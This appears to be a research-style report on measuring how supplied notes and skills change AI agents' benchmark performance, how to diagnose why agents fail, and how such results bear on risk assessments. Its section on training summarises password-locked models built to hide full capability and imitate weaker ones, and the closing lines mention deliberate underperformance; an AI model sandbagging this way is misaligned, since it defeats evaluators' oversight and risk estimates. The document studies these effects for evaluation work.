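The supplied material clearly caused the improvement on the eight tasks that went from no passes to five. Opus never passed three other tasks, including a search through a company's records and a report on investment holdings. These three are not evidence that knowledge was missing, because supplying it changed nothing. Unless the notes were incomplete, something other than their content must have held the agent back.

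Tian and colleagues also shortened the notes for one task, computing an index of publications from a set of web pages. They cut the document from 4,379 bytes to 1,078 by removing the explanations and worked examples and keeping only the house conventions. Opus passed all five attempts with each version and none without notes. So on this task, the agent needed only the conventions and could organise the work by itself.

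The study compares the two conditions for only one configuration. With five runs per task, the agent's true pass rate could be as high as 43% on a task it never passed. The false rules and the shortened notes were each tested on only one task. Some notes also contain ready-made calculations that a capable agent could reconstruct with effort, so the 68-point gain doesn't come only from facts the agent couldn't have known. Automated checks for leaks covered nine of the 15 tasks, and some tasks came from SkillsBench material, so the set isn't wholly new.

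Tian and colleagues designed the tasks so that an agent without the notes would fail. The 0% baseline confirms that the design worked, but it doesn't show how often ordinary professional work depends on private rules. The study is better evidence that an agent given a short page of unfamiliar rules can often apply them correctly in a long task. An evaluator who sees a similar gain from a public handbook can't infer that its contents were equally new to the model.

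### What a small amount of training can bring out

If no prompt or note brings out an ability, a little further training might. The reasoning is that a few examples can't teach a difficult skill from scratch, so a large improvement from them suggests that the model already had most of the skill.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by training models to perform at full strength when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one subject often restored performance on others, even when the subjects had different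 passwords.

Training didn't always work. When trained on demonstrations from a weaker model, the locked models usually stayed well below their full performance, however many examples were used. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct answers. It often worked for code but did much worse on maths when the locked model imitated a model so weak that it almost never produced a correct answer to reward. So if training fails to bring out an ability, that doesn't prove the ability is absent.

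The password models may also be easier to unlock than models whose abilities are hidden for other reasons, because Greenblatt and colleagues specifically trained them to be good at the hidden task. In a small experiment, models that learned the password rule from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it later.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits how many parameters training can change, instead of how many examples it uses. Parameters are the numbers that store what a model has learned, and a large model has billions of them. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of the gap.

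A parameter stored at 32-bit precision holds at most four bytes, so 100 parameters hold at most 400 bytes, less than half the length of Tian and colleagues' shortened notes. A change this small can't contain a textbook, so most of what the model then does must come from its other parameters. The argument is weaker for 10,000 parameters, which could in principle hold 40,000 bytes, enough for a substantial handbook. Some of the early recovery may also come from learning the expected form of an answer, which takes very little information.

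#### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues propose a way to measure how much a model learns from its training data. Before the model trains on each example, the evaluator records how surprising the model finds the correct answer. The surprise is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to that answer, so a probability of one half counts as 1 bit and a probability of one eighth as 3 bits. After training, the evaluator measures the finished model's average surprise on new examples. The excess description length is:

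EDL = (total surprise during the first pass through the *n* examples) − *n* × (average surprise of the finished model on new examples)

Suppose a model's loss on 100 training answers totals 300 bits as it learns, and the finished model's loss averages 1.2 bits per new answer. The excess description length is 300 − (100 × 1.2), or 180 bits. If the training answers were random, the model could learn nothing useful about new ones, so the excess description length would be close to zero however long the training lasted.

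When training brings out an existing ability, the total should be small relative to the improvement, and the amount per example should fall as the dataset grows, because the earliest examples produce most of the improvement. When training teaches a new ability, the total should be large, and the amount per example may rise at first, as it would if the learner had to see many separate pieces before any of them became useful.

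Donoway and colleagues preview experiments that fit these predictions, on models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In one, they first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication, that a later task required. Learning the later task then took one-tenth to one-hundredth as much information and looked like bringing out an existing ability. This test suits the question because the experimenters controlled whether the model had the skill.

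The method measures how much information the model absorbed, which doesn't show whether the information was new. A model could learn a one-sentence rule such as "Overhead is 12% and compounds at every level" from very few examples, even if it had never seen the rule before. By this measure, learning a short private rule would look much like recalling a known one. The method therefore suits broad abilities better than single facts, which a quiz tests more directly. The result also depends on the training method, so comparisons between models need to use the same one. Evaluators also need access to the model's training process, which outsiders often lack.

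### The worth of a note in bits

Bits can also measure how much a note is worth to an agent. If *p*₀ is the pass rate without the note and *p*₁ the pass rate with it:

worth in bits = log₂(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

Each bit represents a doubling of the pass rate. Suppose an agent must find a key hidden in one of eight identical boxes and may open only one. It succeeds one time in eight by guessing and every time with a note that identifies the box, so the note is worth log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

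In the a16z crypto experiment, the notes raised the pass rate from 10% to 70%, a sevenfold increase, or about 2.8 bits (log₂ 7). A rise from 30% to 90% is also a gain of 60 points, but it is only a threefold increase, or 1.6 bits. The skills in SkillsBench added about 0.6 bits on average, while the self-written skills had values between −0.3 and −0.6 bits.

The measure is very sensitive to a low baseline. If Park and Gleason's agent had solved one or three cases without notes instead of two, the same 14 successes with notes would have given 3.8 or 2.2 bits rather than 2.8. The 2.8-bit figure also doesn't describe a typical case among the 20. The notes may have been worth nothing on the two cases the agent already solved, and a great deal on the twelve or so it newly solved.

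The formula fails when the baseline is zero. On a network-intrusion task in SkillsBench, skills raised the pass rate from 0 of 54 runs to 44 of 54, so they appear to be worth infinitely many bits. One lucky success without the skills would have reduced this to 5.5 bits. Reporting a lower limit is more sensible. Tian and colleagues' baseline was 0 of 75, and the Wilson formula allows a true rate of up to about 4.9%. The notes are therefore worth at least 3.8 bits if the 68% pass rate with them is accurate. Even this limit is too high, because the 75 runs cover only 15 tasks and so are not independent.

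Another solution is to make the tasks easier until the baseline rises above zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) did this by showing language models part of a worked solution. Without hints, models scored close to zero on school maths problems unless their training used a very large amount of computing. With half the words of the solution visible, models trained with about a thousandth of that amount scored above 7%. Accuracy rose smoothly as the hints revealed more, and the researchers used this pattern to forecast how larger models would do without hints. The forecasts had a median error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for the usual method.

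An evaluator could give the same partial solution to agents with and without notes, and measure how much the notes help at a hint level where both groups sometimes succeed. But such hints reveal part of the answer to one problem, which general expertise does not. If a hint and the notes contain the same fact, the notes will seem less useful than they are. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested maths and exam questions, not long agent tasks.

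#### Usable information

The formula has a close relative in information theory. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) start from an enemy's encrypted messages. By the classical definition, the messages contain just as much information about the enemy's plans as the decoded text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode them. For anyone else they are almost useless. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to *V*, the set of prediction methods available to the observer:

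usable information = (lowest average surprise achievable in *V* without the input) − (lowest average surprise achievable in *V* with it)

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) applies this to individual cases. The usable information in a case is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that one model gives to the correct answer with the input and the probability that another model gives to it without the input. log₂(*p*₁/*p*₀) has the same form but uses pass rates instead of the probability of one correct answer. The two measures also differ because Ethayarajh and colleagues train a separate model for each condition, while an evaluator usually runs the same agent with and without notes.

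The difference matters for harmful notes. Usable information can be negative in a single case, because an input can mislead. But the definition assumes that the observer can always ignore the input, so the average over all cases can't be negative. Real agents can't always ignore a bad note, which is how the self-written skills could have negative worth on average.

In the encryption example, decoding a message adds no information in the classical sense, but it makes the existing information usable. A note can do the same for something the model already knows. The 2.8 bits in the smart contract experiment therefore measure how much the notes helped that agent, but they don't show how much of the notes' content was new to it.

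### Dividing up the successes on 100 tasks

An evaluator who runs several of these tests on the same tasks will want to know how much of the gain came from recall and how much from new information. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks in four conditions: unaided, with a bare reminder, with notes it wrote itself, and with supplied notes. For simplicity, assume the agent always gets the same result on a given task in a given condition.

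| Tasks | Unaided | Reminder | Own notes | Supplied notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 10 | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| 5 | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| 10 | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| 25 | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| 30 | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| **Passes in total** | **20** | **35** | **40** | **70** |

The supplied notes raise the pass rate from 20% to 70%. One way to divide the 70 successes is to credit each task to the earliest condition in which the agent passes it. The result depends on the order of the conditions:

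| Order after the unaided run | Unaided | Reminder | Own notes | Supplied notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder, own notes, supplied notes | 20 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Own notes, reminder, supplied notes | 20 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Supplied notes, then the others | 20 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The agent did the same things in all three rows. Reminders seem to matter more than the agent's own notes in the top row and much less in the middle row, while in the bottom row the whole gain seems to come from the supplied notes. The agent can solve ten of the tasks with any kind of help, so the gain on those tasks counts toward whichever kind comes first.

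Even when the gain is measured in bits, the reminder's share depends on whether it comes before or after the agent's own notes. The total rise is log₂(70/20), or 1.8 bits, in any order, but the reminder accounts for 0.8 bits if it comes before the notes and 0.2 if it comes after them.

The supplied notes should come last because they add the most information. Their share is then 25 tasks, whatever the order of the other two conditions, and these are the tasks the agent passed only with the notes. The other 25 tasks in the gain needed no supplied facts, so at least half of the 50-point gain was latent ability. Missing knowledge accounts for at most the other half, because a better reminder might have let the agent pass some of those tasks without the notes. Quizzing the agent on the facts needed for the 25 tasks it passed only with the notes would help narrow the estimate.

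Real agents are inconsistent, so an evaluator can credit successes to help that had no effect. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, whatever help it gets. If it tries each task once per condition, the evaluator will on average credit 30 tasks to the unaided run, 21 to the reminder, 15 to the agent's own notes and 10 to the supplied notes. These numbers only reflect four chances to pass each task, but they could be mistaken for a mixture of recall and new information. To measure the effect of repeated attempts, the evaluator can give a second group of agents four unaided runs at each task and count how many tasks they pass at least once. Only successes beyond that number are evidence that the reminders or notes helped.

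## Finding why an agent fails with the knowledge in hand

Claude Opus 4.8 failed every attempt on three of the fifteen private-rule tasks even when it had the rules. The pass rate doesn't show why, because an agent that never opened its notes scores the same zero as one that followed them perfectly but saved the answer in the wrong format. To find the cause, an evaluator has to trace how the agent used the notes throughout the run, from the folder where they start to the file the agent submits.

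| Link | Sign of a break | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The material lacks a fact the answer depends on | Have a person or another agent solve the task from the same material |
| Found | The agent never lists or mentions the notes | Tell it where they are |
| Opened | It sees the title but doesn't load the text, or reads only part | Paste the full text into its instructions |
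| Understood | It misstates a rule, or claims that information is missing | Ask it to restate the rules outside the task |
| Followed | It states a rule correctly, then does something else | Remind it of the notes without adding facts |
| Carried out | It applies the right rule but makes a mistake or gives up | Shrink the task but keep the rules, or tell it to continue |
| Submitted | The right answer is in the record but not in the required file or form | Grade the answer by hand |

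Each test fixes one step in the agent's use of the knowledge. If the agent then passes, that step was the problem. If it still fails, that step may have been fine, or a later step may also be failing.

### Whether the material is sufficient

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied systems that answer questions by searching for documents and passing them to a language model. When such a system answers wrongly, either the search missed something or the model misused what it received. To separate the two, they call a context sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from it. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to name Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

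An evaluator can apply this label without knowing the correct answer, and even a document with a false answer can count as sufficient. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples, so the labelling can be largely automated.

On one set of questions that require combining several facts, 55.4% of the contexts didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The larger models of the time did well when the context was sufficient, but otherwise they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Smaller models often invented answers or declined even when the context was sufficient. The best models answered correctly in 35–62% of cases with insufficient context, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the notes were complete.

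Judging whether the supplied material is sufficient is harder for a long task with a folder of files than for one question and a passage. Often the best evidence is that another agent succeeds with the same material. Qwen3.6-Plus failed the product-cost task, but Opus always passed it with the same document, so the document didn't cause Qwen's failure. Opus never passed three of the tasks, and neither did Qwen, so the pass rates don't show whether the notes for those tasks were complete.

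### Whether the agent opens the notes

In SkillsBench, Li and colleagues counted how often agents opened at least one of the skills supplied with a task. These are five of their 18 configurations:

| Configuration | Runs that opened a skill | Pass rate, all runs with skills available | Pass rate, runs that opened one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 99.2% | 66.5% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 90.4% | 60.8% | 63.0% |
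| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 68.2% | 61.2% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands | 54.0% | 52.8% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in OpenHands | 46.4% | 20.1% | 29.8% |

GPT-5.5 in Codex opened a skill in all but two of its 261 runs and still failed a third of the time. Across all 18 configurations, agents opened a skill in 73% of runs, and a rough calculation from the published rates suggests that about two thirds of the failures were in those runs. Li and colleagues conclude that finding skills is usually not the bottleneck. But they counted a run if the agent opened any skill, and most tasks came with several, so some agents may have missed the one they needed.

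Gemini 3.1 Pro opened skills far less often in OpenHands than in Google's own harness, but did at least as well when it opened one. Its lower overall score in OpenHands may therefore come partly from opening skills less often. This evidence is only suggestive, because the model chose when to open them.

*SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether agents open a skill and whether they follow it, using 79 published skills and 177 tasks. The agents saw only each skill's name, short description and location, and had to open the file to read the procedure. In Claude Code, GPT-5.5 opened the relevant skill in 97.2% of runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 did so in only 32.4%. In Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened it in 65.0% of runs and GLM-5.1 in 70.6%.

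When Han and colleagues increased the number of installed skills from one to ten, agents opened the right one less often, but further increases to 20 and 30 made little difference. Agents that missed the right skill usually opened none, and rarely opened a wrong one.

They also pasted the full skill into the instructions in Codex to test whether models were failing because they hadn't opened it. Scores rose most for models that had rarely opened skills. In tasks where a model used the skill either way, pasting it in made little difference to how well the model followed it. If pasting improves scores a lot, an evaluator can therefore attribute the failure to retrieval.

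### The recitation test

Tian and colleagues designed a recitation test to find out whether Qwen3.6-Plus understood the private rules it was failing to apply. With the rules supplied, Qwen had passed only 17 of 75 runs on their fifteen tasks in the OpenCode harness. The test used two tasks small enough to fit into one conversation. One was the product-cost task, which Qwen solved in plain conversations, and the other scored the risk of clauses in contracts. Qwen had failed all five harness runs on each of these two tasks.

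In the first turn of each conversation, Qwen had to restate the private rules in a fixed format without solving anything. The product-cost task had four rules, which covered the overhead rate, how it compounds, a value of zero for unpriced parts, and a value of −1 for any part listed among its own components. The contract task had six, including point values for keywords, a cap per clause, and multipliers for certain jurisdictions. Qwen then received the task and its data, and had to produce the final answer.

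Tian and colleagues designed the test to catch a model that recites the rules correctly but then gets the answer wrong. The model restated every rule and solved the task in all 20 conversations, ten per task. For each task, Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 1 in 3,000 that chance alone would produce a difference this large from the five failed harness runs.

In the conversations, Qwen didn't have to find files, use tools or write its result to a file in the required form, so Tian and colleagues suspect those steps made it fail in the harness. Qwen still passed three of the other tasks in the harness in three runs out of five.

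Unlike the harness, the conversations also asked Qwen to restate the rules, which reminded it of them, much like the list of rules that helped GPT-5.1 on CL-bench. In the harness, Qwen may have read and understood the document but not applied it, which would be a failure to follow the rules rather than a problem with tools. The contract task was also smaller in the conversations, with five contracts covering five of the six jurisdictions.

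An evaluator could separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time. They could drop the opening turn from the conversation. Inside the harness, they could paste in the document and data, ask Qwen to restate the rules before starting, or accept its answer as plain text. The wrong answers would also help identify the cause, but Tian and colleagues did not release the records of these runs. In the fan example, $112 in a correctly formatted file would mean that Qwen had ignored the house rule. If the file contained $125.44 but was in the wrong format, Qwen's only mistake would have been in submitting the result.

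### Whether the agent follows what it has read

In CL-bench, Dou and colleagues put all the necessary material in the prompt, so models don't have to find or open it. A model without this material solved less than 1% of the tasks, while the best of ten models from 2025 solved 23.7% with it.

Each model ignored something in the material in 55–66% of its failed answers, misapplied it in 60–66%, and broke a formatting instruction in 33–46%. Many answers had more than one of these errors. The stronger models ignored less, but they misapplied the material about as often as the weaker ones. At most 3.3% of failures were refusals, in which the model typically claimed to lack information it had been given.

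In one task, Gemini 3 Pro had the manual for a fictional drone delivery system, and the user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods using a function that doesn't exist. Gemini correctly refused to use the function. But the alternative it wrote left out the request for airspace clearance that the manual requires, and didn't fill in which drone to send or where to send it.

Near misses like this are common. Zhong and colleagues found 281 tasks that GPT-5.1 failed by exactly one grading criterion. Three quarters of those criteria checked a local rule rather than a fact. For example, a log must contain an exact warning phrase whenever an event number is missing. Over three quarters of the benchmark's local rules can't be inferred from the user's question, so a search based on the question can easily miss them. Zhong and colleagues tried twelve existing methods for retrieving, reorganising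 or checking the material, and none raised the pass rate by more than one point.

Newer models still have trouble with such tasks when images are included. On *CLBench-V*, which has 3,443 of these tasks, the best of six models scored 0.28 overall. InternVL3.5-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-Plus led on its separate parts, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

Agents that open a skill also tend to follow only part of it. Han and colleagues checked each run against requirements that a strong model was unlikely to meet without reading the skill. The last two columns give the average weighted share of requirements the agent met and of prohibitions it respected, counting only runs in which it opened the relevant skill.

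| Configuration | Opened the skill | Requirements met | Prohibitions respected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Claude Code | 97.2% | 62.5% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 96.6% | 49.0% | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 94.0% | 63.8% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Codex | 88.1% | 62.6% | 72.1% |
| GLM-5.1 in Claude Code | 32.4% | 63.8% | 63.2% |
| GLM-5.1 in Codex | 70.6% | 59.9% | 61.6% |

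In Claude Code, GLM-5.1 followed skills about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 once it had opened them, but it opened a third as many. GPT-5.5 in Codex opened nearly every skill but then met fewer than half of the requirements, a pattern Han and colleagues call "read-and-skip". Pasting the skill into the instructions would help GLM-5.1 much more than GPT-5.5, which needs something closer to a checklist it has to complete before finishing.

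Some of the requirements evidently depended less on the skill than Han and colleagues intended. A rough calculation from their published averages, which aren't fully consistent, suggests that GLM-5.1 met over a third of the requirements in Claude Code even in runs where it never opened the skill. Reading the skill therefore probably changed the agent's behaviour less than a score of 63.8% suggests.

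### Carrying out the work and handing it in

An agent can know the right rule and still make mistakes in applying it. In one SkillsBench task, an agent had to calculate how far an earthquake was from the nearest boundary of a tectonic plate. It identified the earthquake and used the correct formula, but chose the wrong point on the boundary and answered 3,562 km instead of 3,878 km. Reminding it of the formula would not have helped. A better test gives the agent the same rules but less work, for instance by supplying a short list of boundary points to choose from. If the agent passes the smaller version but fails the full one, the problem is in execution.

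An agent that stops early can look incapable. In such cases, the run ends with much of its budget unused and the agent claims the task is finished or impossible, as when the smart contract agent abandoned a sound attack because it misestimated the profit. The evaluator can restart the run from that point and tell the agent to continue, without adding any facts. If the agent ran out of budget instead, the evaluator can test it with a larger one.

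Submission problems are the easiest to confirm, because the evaluator can grade the answer by hand. One SkillsBench agent had to extract five formulas from a document and write each on its own line. It added headings, so the checking program counted six entries and failed it. Another agent never created the required report, and all eight checks failed. A missing file is poor evidence about the cause, since a failure at any earlier step can lead to one.

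Automatic labels don't help much in finding the cause of a failure. Li and colleagues classify 87.8% of the failures in runs with skills as verification failures and 3.1% as timeouts. A verification failure could come from a misread rule, an arithmetic mistake or a stray heading, so an evaluator still has to read the runs.

### When the notes are the cause

The notes themselves may have caused the failure, so the evaluator should also run the task without them. If the agent passes more often without the notes, removing one part of them at a time can show which part lowers the pass rate.

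A false lesson can mislead a capable agent, as in the capture-the-flag exercise that required timing a program's responses. Chacko and colleagues describe the lesson as a mistaken conclusion about cause and effect that the agent had drawn from a few earlier runs. It led the agent towards symbolic execution, which works through a program's possible paths but doesn't measure how long they take.

A skill can also remove a safeguard. For a SkillsBench task on reading vital signs from radar data, an agent wrote its own skill containing a script to run. The human-written skill cross-checked the result by another method, but the script only tested whether the result fell within a range, which was so wide that an implausible result passed.

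Sound advice can make a task harder. Li and colleagues read runs from tasks where skills had lowered the pass rate, and found three recurring problems. Some skills led agents to attempt elaborate optimisation when a simple method would have worked, as in a task on adaptive cruise control. Others replaced a better approach that the agent would have used by default, or relied on software that the agent couldn't debug. The drops were small enough to be due to chance, but the runs make these explanations plausible. Li and colleagues recommend that each skill state its expected cost, when not to use it, and a simpler method to fall back on.

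An agent may also fail because its input is long. Every model that Dou and colleagues examined did worse on CL-bench as the input grew, and Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell by over 20% between the shortest and longest inputs. But tasks with longer inputs may also be harder in other ways. Adding irrelevant pages to the same notes, while leaving the task unchanged, would better isolate the effect of length.

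Following a procedure halfway may be worse than not having it. Han and colleagues compared 779 runs in which an agent opened the relevant skill with runs of the same model on the same task without any skills. They scored how closely the agent followed the skill from 0 to 1, with requirements weighted 70% and prohibitions 30%. Agents completed less of the task than they did without skills when they scored below about 0.5, and more when they scored above it. One possible reason is that an agent commits to the prescribed tools and then can't finish the task with them. But a run that fails for an unrelated reason will score badly on both following the skill and completing the task, so the comparison probably exaggerates the harm. The automatic grader was least consistent for middling scores, so the 0.5 threshold is approximate.

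### A decision procedure

Once the evaluator has checked that the material is sufficient and that the agent does no better without the notes, they can use a few questions to classify the failure as one of retrieval, early stopping, comprehension or execution. Comprehension failures include cases where the agent understands a rule but doesn't apply it, and execution failures include problems submitting the result.

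| Question, in order | Test | Verdict if the agent now passes |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent miss the passage that matters? | Paste the passage into its instructions | Retrieval |
| Did the run end with work unfinished? | Tell the agent to continue, or raise the budget | Early stopping |
| Did it misstate a rule or not apply it? | Explain the rule if it misstated it, otherwise remind it to follow the notes | Comprehension |
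| Did it apply the rules but get the result wrong? | Shrink the task, or correct the format by hand | Execution |

Suppose an agent has to calculate the cost of the fan from the earlier example, which now includes a remote control with no listed price. Under the handbook's rules, unpriced parts count as zero, so the correct answer is still $125.44. The agent opens the handbook and writes down that overhead is 12% at every level and that unpriced parts count as zero. It correctly calculates the motor's cost as $112. Then it searches the files for the remote control's price, finds nothing, reports that the total can't be determined, and stops with 85% of its budget left.

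The agent read the relevant rule and copied it down, so retrieval isn't the problem. The failure looks like early stopping, so the evaluator restarts the run five times from the point where the agent gave up without an answer and tells it to continue until it has a total. Each time, the agent searches for longer, then estimates that the remote control costs $8 and submits a wrong total of ($112 + $8) × 1.12, or $134.40.

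The evaluator then asks about the rule in a fresh conversation that includes the handbook, and the model states it correctly. In five more restarts, the evaluator tells the agent to check every line of its calculation against the handbook, without mentioning prices or the remote control. The agent submits $125.44 every time. The evaluator classifies the failure as one of comprehension, because the agent knew the rule but did not apply it. A larger budget would not have helped, but a final check against the handbook would probably prevent similar mistakes.

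If the agent had passed only two of those five restarts, the reminder would have fixed one problem and exposed another. The evaluator would then keep the reminder in place and go through the remaining questions again for the three runs that failed.

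## What the results say about a model's capabilities and risks

People deciding whether to release a model, or how much to worry about it, want to know what someone could do with it. Pass rates can understate or overstate this. In the *Beyond Copying* experiment, supplying the published answer to an old attack raised the success rate on altered contracts from 62.3% to 72.1%. The 72.1% is the better guide to what an attacker who has read about old attacks could do to a new contract. Testing without the answers would give an estimate about 10 points too low, and testing with them on the original contracts would give 85.2%, which is 13 points too high.

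The errors can be much larger. In the a16z crypto experiment, notes raised the pass rate from 10% to 70%, so the model looks nearly harmless or dangerous depending on which figure is used. Neither figure measures how often an informed attacker would succeed against a contract that the notes' author had never seen.

### Which claim each design supports

| Claim | What the agent receives | What success shows | What failure shows |
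|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided ability | The target and the goal | A user who knows nothing about the field could get this result | Little, since an informed user might still succeed |
| Ability with public knowledge | Also notes from public material, by an author who hasn't seen the test cases | Anyone with similar notes could get this result | These notes weren't enough, though better ones might be |
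| Ability with an expert | A specialist who steers the run and checks the work | The two can do it together, but the specialist may be doing most of it | Similar specialists would probably fail too |
| Upper limit | Everything short of a finished solution, with a large budget and several configurations | Little about new cases | The agent probably can't do it with less help |

Testing an agent without supplied knowledge or internet access can underestimate what a novice could do with it, because in real use the agent may find public notes on the web by itself.

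Setting an upper limit on a model's capabilities also requires tasks that the model fails. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR concluded that it could not set a limit without writing more hard tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

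### Whose knowledge counts

Notes add to a risk only if the people who might cause harm can get them. AISI suggests using elicitation experiments to represent different kinds of malicious actor. A plain prompt and a small budget could represent a casual user, while a team of agents with prompts written by a specialist could represent an organised group. In AISI's account, an actor needs domain expertise both to write good prompts and to judge the answers.

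Notes weaken the link between expertise and the person who has it, since an expert can write them once and anyone can copy them. What matters is then the price. For an attacker who can retry until the agent succeeds:

average cost per success = (cost of one attempt / pass rate) + (cost of the notes / number of successes they serve)

Suppose an attempt costs $10, and the agent succeeds 10% of the time without notes and 70% of the time with them. The average cost per success is then $100 without notes and about $14 with them, before counting the cost of writing the notes. If the notes cost $5,000 to write, the savings cover that after about 58 successes. Writing them would be worthwhile for a criminal group with hundreds of targets, but not for someone with only one. If the group then posts the notes online, the person with one target can use them for free.

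This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If the agent always exploits the same one of ten targets and never the other nine, retrying won't help with those nine, and the notes are worth more than the formula implies.

Many useful notes are easy to produce from public material. Park and Gleason had an AI analyse past attacks from a public collection, which an attacker could also do. EvoHunt's playbooks, which agents wrote from public advisories, helped smaller models that had played no part in writing them. By contrast, a former employee may have a company's internal network map when a far more skilled stranger doesn't. An assessor should therefore treat public notes as available to every actor, and private documents as available only to actors who could plausibly obtain them.

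Notes can replace the expertise needed to write a prompt better than they can replace the expertise needed to judge the answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes exercises in which people tried to plan biological or chemical attacks with the model's help. Users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Someone attacking a smart contract needs less such judgement, because a test on a copy of the blockchain shows whether the attack makes money. Gains from notes are therefore more likely to extend to novices in fields where a program can check the result.

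Some risk thresholds already specify whose knowledge matters. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. The first is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such a weapon. A test of this should include expert notes only if those people could get them. The second is whether a model could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a new weapon. If one of those specialists writes the notes for that test, the evaluator has supplied expertise that the model is supposed to provide itself.

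### Forecasting from gains

AISI also sees elicitation as a promising way to forecast later models' abilities with few resources, because what a model can do today with a lot of help may indicate what later models will do with less help.

One comparison from the SkillsBench results suggests that a model's score with skills may help forecast a later model's score without them. On the same 83 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 29.9% of attempts without skills and 43.6% with human-written ones. GPT-6 Luna, a later model, passed 45.5% without skills, so the forecast would have been off by about two points. However, this is a single pair of models from different developers, tested in different studies, and GPT-6 Luna may have seen some of the public benchmark in training. The forecast also would not have included when a later model would reach that score.

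A gain from supplied knowledge should be a better guide to what future models can do alone when that knowledge is public. Public procedures tend to end up in training data, so a later model may not need the notes. But the next model won't know a private rule either, such as the 12% overhead in the product-cost task, unless someone publishes it. A gain from private facts therefore shows what people who have those facts can do with the model now, but is almost no help in predicting what future models will do alone.

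A better test would be to check on CyberGym whether new models do as well without a description of the flaw as older models did with one.

### When a test bounds the risk

A safety case usually needs a limit on what could go wrong, so assessors want to know when a test provides one. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out the assumptions behind such a claim. It defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The procedure has four steps, which for smart contracts might look like this:

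1. **Choose a measure of risk**, such as the money that lone attackers could steal in a year using the model.
2. **Build a proxy task** that is similar to the real one or contains easier parts of it, such as attacking copies of contracts.
3. **Elicit** the best performance on the proxy.
4. **Extrapolate** from the proxy to the original measure.

In the third step, a team of testers stands in for the people who might misuse the model. If the testers are at least as capable as those people, their best result should be an upper limit on what the attackers could achieve. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber all likely lone-wolf terrorists and are more skilled. The testers can't match the whole open-source community, but they can read the same published methods that a terrorist can.

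That comparison includes labour and skill, but the experiments with supplied knowledge suggest it should also include information. On the private-rule tasks, a hundred contractors without the rules might have failed as completely as Claude Opus 4.8 did. The argument about published methods also applies to public notes, provided the testers look for them. It doesn't apply to an attacker with inside information, so the testers also need a realistic version of that information.

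Redwood's argument also applies only to a stationary deployment, in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. Because methods improve, Redwood recommends repeating the evaluation periodically. This works for gradual change, but new knowledge often becomes available suddenly. An agent that can't find a flaw on Monday may exploit it on Tuesday because someone has published a description, and no sensible retesting schedule would catch that. Evaluators can prepare by giving the agent descriptions of past flaws and testing whether it can exploit them, to estimate what it could do once a new flaw is described publicly.

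Repeating the evaluation is useful only if the developer can act on the result. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can add safeguards when new notes make the model more dangerous. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't take it back, and notes that anyone writes later can make it more capable. Before release, the evaluator would therefore have to estimate an upper limit on how much future notes could help the model.

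If an assessor adds a safety margin to the measured pass rate to allow for supplied knowledge, the margin has to come from experiments in the same field, with the kind of knowledge an attacker might get. Average gains from supplied knowledge range from about 2 points for developers' repository guides to 16.6 for SkillsBench and 68 for the private-rule tasks. An assessor who measured 20% unaided and added 17 points would estimate 37%, which would be high enough if the real gain were 2 points but far too low if it were 68.

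Even good human notes may fail to bring out a model's best performance. Redwood Research points out that models may do worse imitating people than using strategies suited to their own strengths. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants did. Notes can make this problem worse. On the exam timetable task, human-written skills led DeepSeek away from a simple method that worked. To estimate an upper limit, an evaluator should try several sets of notes, including some written by agents, as well as no notes at all, then choose the best option and measure its performance on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

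All these bounds also assume that the model is trying, because a model that deliberately underperformed could make every measured figure too low.

### Hidden ability or the author's work?

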